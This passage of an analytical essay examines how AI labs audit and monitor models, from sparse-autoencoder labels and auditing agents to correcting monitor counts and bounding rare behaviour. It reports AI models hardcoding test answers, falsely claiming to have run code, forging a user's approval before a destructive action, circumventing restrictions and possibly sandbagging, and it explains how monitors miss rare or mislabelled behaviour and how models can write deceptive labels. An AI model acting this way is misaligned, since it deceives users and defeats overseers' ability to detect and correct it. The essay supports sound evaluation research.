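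Sheshadri and colleagues chose this case to show what the tool could do. Three other tools did better on the same model, with 14 or 15 successes. Overall, SAEs gave little benefit. With chat alone, the agent found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of all attempts. The best tool, which had another model write varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

An agent may fail to make use of an informative label. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected test answers. The SAE tool returned a feature labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", which is close to the hidden behaviour. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code but never tested for hardcoded answers. A more capable agent might have made the connection, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that better agents may need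 less help with their tools.

False leads take up review time, and when an investigator has a fixed budget, they can also prevent the real problem from being found. One tool steered the model towards honesty, which often made it admit to faults it did not have. The agent using it investigated those confessions instead of looking for the real behaviour, and its success rate fell to 22.3%. This tool did not use feature labels, but a misleading label could have the same effect on an auditor with a deadline.

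### Evidence behind findings in system cards

In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the tests it ran on the model, Anthropic listed SAE features among the tools it was trying out in its alignment assessment. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods used on Claude Mythos Preview, gives examples of the labels, including "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". Anthropic used gradients to identify the features that mattered causally. This is evidence that a feature influenced the output, but it does not show that a label such as "avoiding suspicion" correctly describes the influence.

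According to Der, Kamath and Thompson, in *Turn-Averaged Sparse Autoencoders*, Anthropic's researchers typically start with transcripts of concerning behaviour and then identify important features that are active in them. A wrong label does less damage when researchers work in this order, because the transcript already shows what the model did, but the label can still mislead them about why the model did it. The method is also little help with behaviour that nobody has noticed yet.

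In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that the model was aware these actions were transgressive. The first claim rests on observable behaviour and the second on interpretability analyses, so an error in those analyses could overturn the second claim without affecting the first.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports using natural language autoencoders (NLAs) instead of SAE labels. A Claude-based investigator read transcripts alongside NLA descriptions and looked for places where the descriptions differed from what the model had said. Claude then clustered these findings, and people reviewed the clusters. The resulting patterns had names such as "Fabrication awareness", "Suppressing a material caveat"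 and "Knowingly failing a refusal evaluation".

In the example of fabrication awareness, the model wrote two new versions of the computer opponent in a browser game and said that one "wins decisively" in its runs. The model had no way to run code in that session, so the transcript alone proves that the claim was false. The NLA descriptions at those words included "never actually ran it in the session", which Anthropic takes as evidence that the model knew the claim was false.

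The NLA descriptions are weaker evidence than the transcript because they often contain false claims. A useful control would be a session in which the model actually ran the game and wrote the same sentence. If the NLA still described the result as invented, its description of the original session would be weak evidence that the model invented that result.

The patterns also can't show how common these behaviours are, because Anthropic mostly used transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged as concerning, and the internal states came from an early version of the model. Anthropic considered the patterns similar to those in earlier models and did not see any of them as a sign of significant misalignment.

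### Correcting a count

A count of flagged conversations includes false alarms and omits the cases that the monitor missed. An analyst who knows the monitor's sensitivity and specificity can correct for both. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of other conversations that it does not flag.

If a share *p* of all conversations are real cases, the flagged share is

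flagged = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p).

Solving for *p* gives

p = (flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to correct for imperfect medical tests.

Take a monitor that uses the label "asks for help deceiving someone" and flags 300 of 10,000 conversations. Its sensitivity is 0.80 and its specificity is 0.98. The corrected share is

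p = (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / 0.78 ≈ 0.0128,

or about 1.3%, instead of the 3% that the raw count suggests.

| | Real cases | Other conversations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 103 | 197 | 300 |
| Not flagged | 25 | 9,675 | 9,700 |
| Total | 128 | 9,872 | 10,000 |

Only about a third of the monitor's flags are correct, although it classifies almost 98% of conversations correctly. Real cases are so rare that wrongly flagging 2% of the other conversations produces more flags than the real cases do.

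The result depends heavily on the specificity. The next table keeps the 300 flags and the sensitivity of 0.80:

| Specificity | Corrected share of real cases | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.970 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.975 | 0.6% | 17% |
| 0.980 | 1.3% | 34% |
| 0.985 | 1.9% | 51% |
| 0.990 | 2.5% | 68% |

With a specificity of 0.97, false alarms alone would produce all 300 flags. An analyst who knows only that the specificity is between 0.97 and 0.99 can't tell whether the behaviour is absent or affects one conversation in 40. If the specificity is below 0.97, the formula gives a negative number, which means the error rates don't fit the data or that chance produced fewer false alarms than expected.

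### Getting the error rates from a human-checked sample

Checking only the flagged conversations shows how many flags are right, but not how many cases the monitor missed. People also need to check a random sample of the unflagged conversations, without knowing which ones the monitor flagged.

In the example, suppose they check all 300 flagged conversations and find 103 real cases. They also check 1,000 of the 9,700 unflagged conversations and find three. Scaling those three up gives about 29 missed cases, so the estimated total is 132. The estimated error rates are then

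sensitivity = 103 / 132 ≈ 0.78

specificity = (9,700 − 29) / (10,000 − 132) ≈ 0.98.

The analyst does not need the correction formula for these 10,000 conversations, because the sample already gives an estimate of the total. The error rates are useful for correcting later counts when nobody has checked a new sample.

Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the missed cases. Finding three in 1,000 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 85 missed cases among the 9,700. The total could therefore be between 109 and 188, and the sensitivity between 55% and 94%. Even so, this is more precise than checking 1,300 conversations chosen at random from the full 10,000, which would include about 17 real cases and give a range of about 76 to 209 for the total.

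Human mistakes matter more than usual here. If the judges wrongly count 3 in every 1,000 unflagged conversations as missed cases, they will report about 29 missed cases even if there are none. A second judge should therefore check every missed case that the first one reports.

The measured rates may not apply to other data. The share of correct flags changes with how common the behaviour is, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If 20% of conversations were real cases, 91% of this monitor's flags would be correct, compared with 34% in the original example. Sensitivity can also vary by language or subject, as the classifiers' lower flag rate on translated text suggests. An analyst who applies one average sensitivity to all of them may report differences that come from the monitor rather than the conversations.

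### Comparing two models

The same problem affects comparisons between models. The post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, November 2026) examines a figure from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts from an automated audit, and a judge model scored each transcript for evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. A score of at least 6 is supposed to mean that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of the transcripts scored at least 6, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

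Neither figure directly measures how often the models thought they were in a test. If sensitivity were 0.80 and specificity 0.90 (both invented values), the corrected shares would be 47% for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Mythos 5.1, so the true increase would be larger than the reported one. But if specificity were 0.90 for the older model and 0.78 for the newer one, false alarms could account for the whole increase. This could happen if the newer model's internal states more often produced descriptions that mention tests, regardless of what the model was doing. Analysts therefore need to measure the error rates for each model separately.

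The post criticises the system card for leaving the prevalence of evaluation awareness unclear and for giving little or no estimate of how that awareness changes the model's behaviour. The second criticism matters even if the 43% is accurate. A judge that reads descriptions of internal states can find a plausible connection between a state and a choice, but testing the connection requires an intervention.

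### Rare behaviour in monitoring reports

When a behaviour is very rare, even an excellent monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Anthropic's September 2026 system card reports that Fable 5.1 circumvented restrictions to achieve a user's goal in less than 0.01% of monitored completions. A monitor with a specificity of 99.99% would wrongly flag about 0.01% of completions, so a rate this low is hard to interpret without reading the flagged cases.

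The system card describes several cases. In one, a destructive operation required the user's explicit approval, and the model supplied a quotation of the user approving it that the user had never written. This finding does not depend on the monitor's label, because the user's actual messages are in the conversation log.

Reading the flagged cases removes false alarms but doesn't find the real cases that the monitor missed. If the monitor catches half of the real cases, a confirmed rate of 0.01% means a true rate of 0.02%. If it catches one in ten, the true rate is 0.1%.

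### Concluding that something is absent

The same system card states that Anthropic's monitoring "did not surface" any sandbagging, overtly malicious actions or long-term strategic deception. This is a weaker claim than saying the model does not do these things, and how much weaker depends on how well the search worked.

In one of Anthropic's checks for sandbagging, a model graded 300 randomly chosen transcripts from cybersecurity tests and scored none of them above 1 out of 10. If the grader would detect every case, this result puts the share of transcripts with sandbagging below about 1%, at 95% confidence. If it can't detect skilful sandbagging at all, the check puts no upper limit on how often skilful sandbagging occurs.

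More tests lower the limit slowly. Part of the automated audit in the same system card used about 4,100 investigations per model. If none of them had shown a certain behaviour, it could still occur in up to about 0.07% of similar situations. Anthropic accepts that some behaviours are too rare to characterise well with any feasible number of investigations, and describes how a model could exploit this by acting harmfully with a very low probability. An action taken one time in a million would have a 0.4% chance of appearing in 4,100 investigations, but would happen about ten times in 10 million uses.

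A result can also become outdated. Anthropic had tested its computer-use training environments for ways a model could cheat. A later audit found that around half of them rewarded hacking or left an accessible way to do it. The original tests had used older, less capable models that could not find some of the hacks, and Anthropic had not retested the older environments after improving its methods.

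Clusters are also poor evidence of absence because they can miss rare cases. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio, which looks for patterns across many conversations, can miss a single case of extreme misuse. The labelling step can also hide misuse. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 conversations in a cluster involve misuse. Clio's labeller reads 50 summaries from the cluster, and there is about a 36% chance that none of the 20 is among them. If one or two are, the labeller will probably still name the cluster after the other 48 or 49.

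### When a keyword search misses a feature

An auditor who wants to monitor a model for deception may search an SAE's labels for words such as "deceive" and "mislead", then monitor the features that match. Suppose three features respond to deception, and monitoring any one of them would reveal it. The search has a 30% chance of missing each feature, perhaps because its label is wrong or uses different words.

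If the labelling errors are independent, the chance of missing all three is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027,

or 2.7%. If the errors are completely shared, all three labels fail together and the chance is 30%. Having three features then provides no more protection than having one.

Real cases probably fall in between. A simple model assumes that the labels share one outcome with probability *c* and are otherwise independent. The chance of missing all three is then

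0.3 × c + 0.027 × (1 − c).

Here *c* is also the correlation between the errors of any two labels. One study found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine language models acting as judges, which would make the chance about 13%. Nobody has shown that labelling errors are equally correlated, but there are good reasons to expect some correlation. One labeller usually writes all the labels, using the same instructions and the same kind of text. If it describes deception in softer terms, such as "diplomatic wording", it may do so for all three features. The auditor may also choose search words that miss all three.

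An empty search is weaker evidence that a model doesn't have a problem when labelling errors are shared than when they are independent. Suppose there is a 10% chance beforehand that the model has the problem, and monitoring never raises a false alarm. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to about 0.3% if the errors are independent, but only to 3.2% if they are completely shared.

These calculations assume that suitable features exist. If there is a 20% chance that the SAE has no feature for the behaviour, the search will fail at least 20% of the time, however good the labels are. Features labelled "deception" may also respond only to text about deception, and not to a model's own lies, as in the game where models lied about their role.

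An auditor can reduce shared errors by having a different model label the features from different text. A better method, which avoids relying on the labels, is to collect transcripts in which the model is known to show the behaviour and search all the features for ones that distinguish these transcripts from similar ones without the behaviour. The auditor can also hide known cases in the data and check how many the full search finds.

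Independent checks matter most if the labeller is not trustworthy. *Deceptive Automated Interpretability* (Lermen, Dziemian and Pérez-Campanero Antolín, 2025) found that language models can write misleading labels that still score well. An auditor therefore can't rely on high scores to rule out a hidden feature when an untrusted model wrote the labels.

### What to disclose

Readers can judge a claim based on labels only if they know how the researchers found the category, tested the label and searched the data. The details they need depend on the claim:

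| Claim | What readers need to know |
|---|---|
| A named feature or cluster exists | The exact label; the feature's SAE, layer and index number, or the clustering run; the labeller and the examples it saw; every test of the label, including those it failed |
| A lead turned into a finding | How the researchers chose the material; how many other leads they followed; which evidence would remain if the label were wrong |
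| A behaviour has a certain frequency | The population and sampling method; the raw count; the sensitivity and specificity, with the number of human-checked items behind each; the corrected range |
| A behaviour was not found | The search words and the data covered; the share of known cases that the same search finds; the lowest frequency it could reliably detect; the date and the version of the model |

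Developers may have good reasons to withhold some of this, such as search words or settings that would help people avoid detection. They can still publish the error rates, or let an outside evaluator check them.

A report that states only "We found no evidence of deception" gives readers no numbers to calculate with. A more useful report would state, to use invented numbers, that the researchers searched 65,000 labels from one layer for 12 words, monitored the 40 matching features in 2,000 randomly chosen transcripts, and found no lies. It would add that the same features fired in 31 of 50 other transcripts that contained known lies.

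A reader could then work out that the search catches about 62% of lies like the known ones. Finding no cases in 2,000 transcripts gives an upper limit of 0.15% for lies that the search can detect, and dividing by 0.62 gives about 0.24% for all lies of that kind. The true limit is somewhat higher, because the 62% is a rough estimate from 50 transcripts. The limit also doesn't cover lies unlike the 50 known ones, so the report should also describe the known lies.
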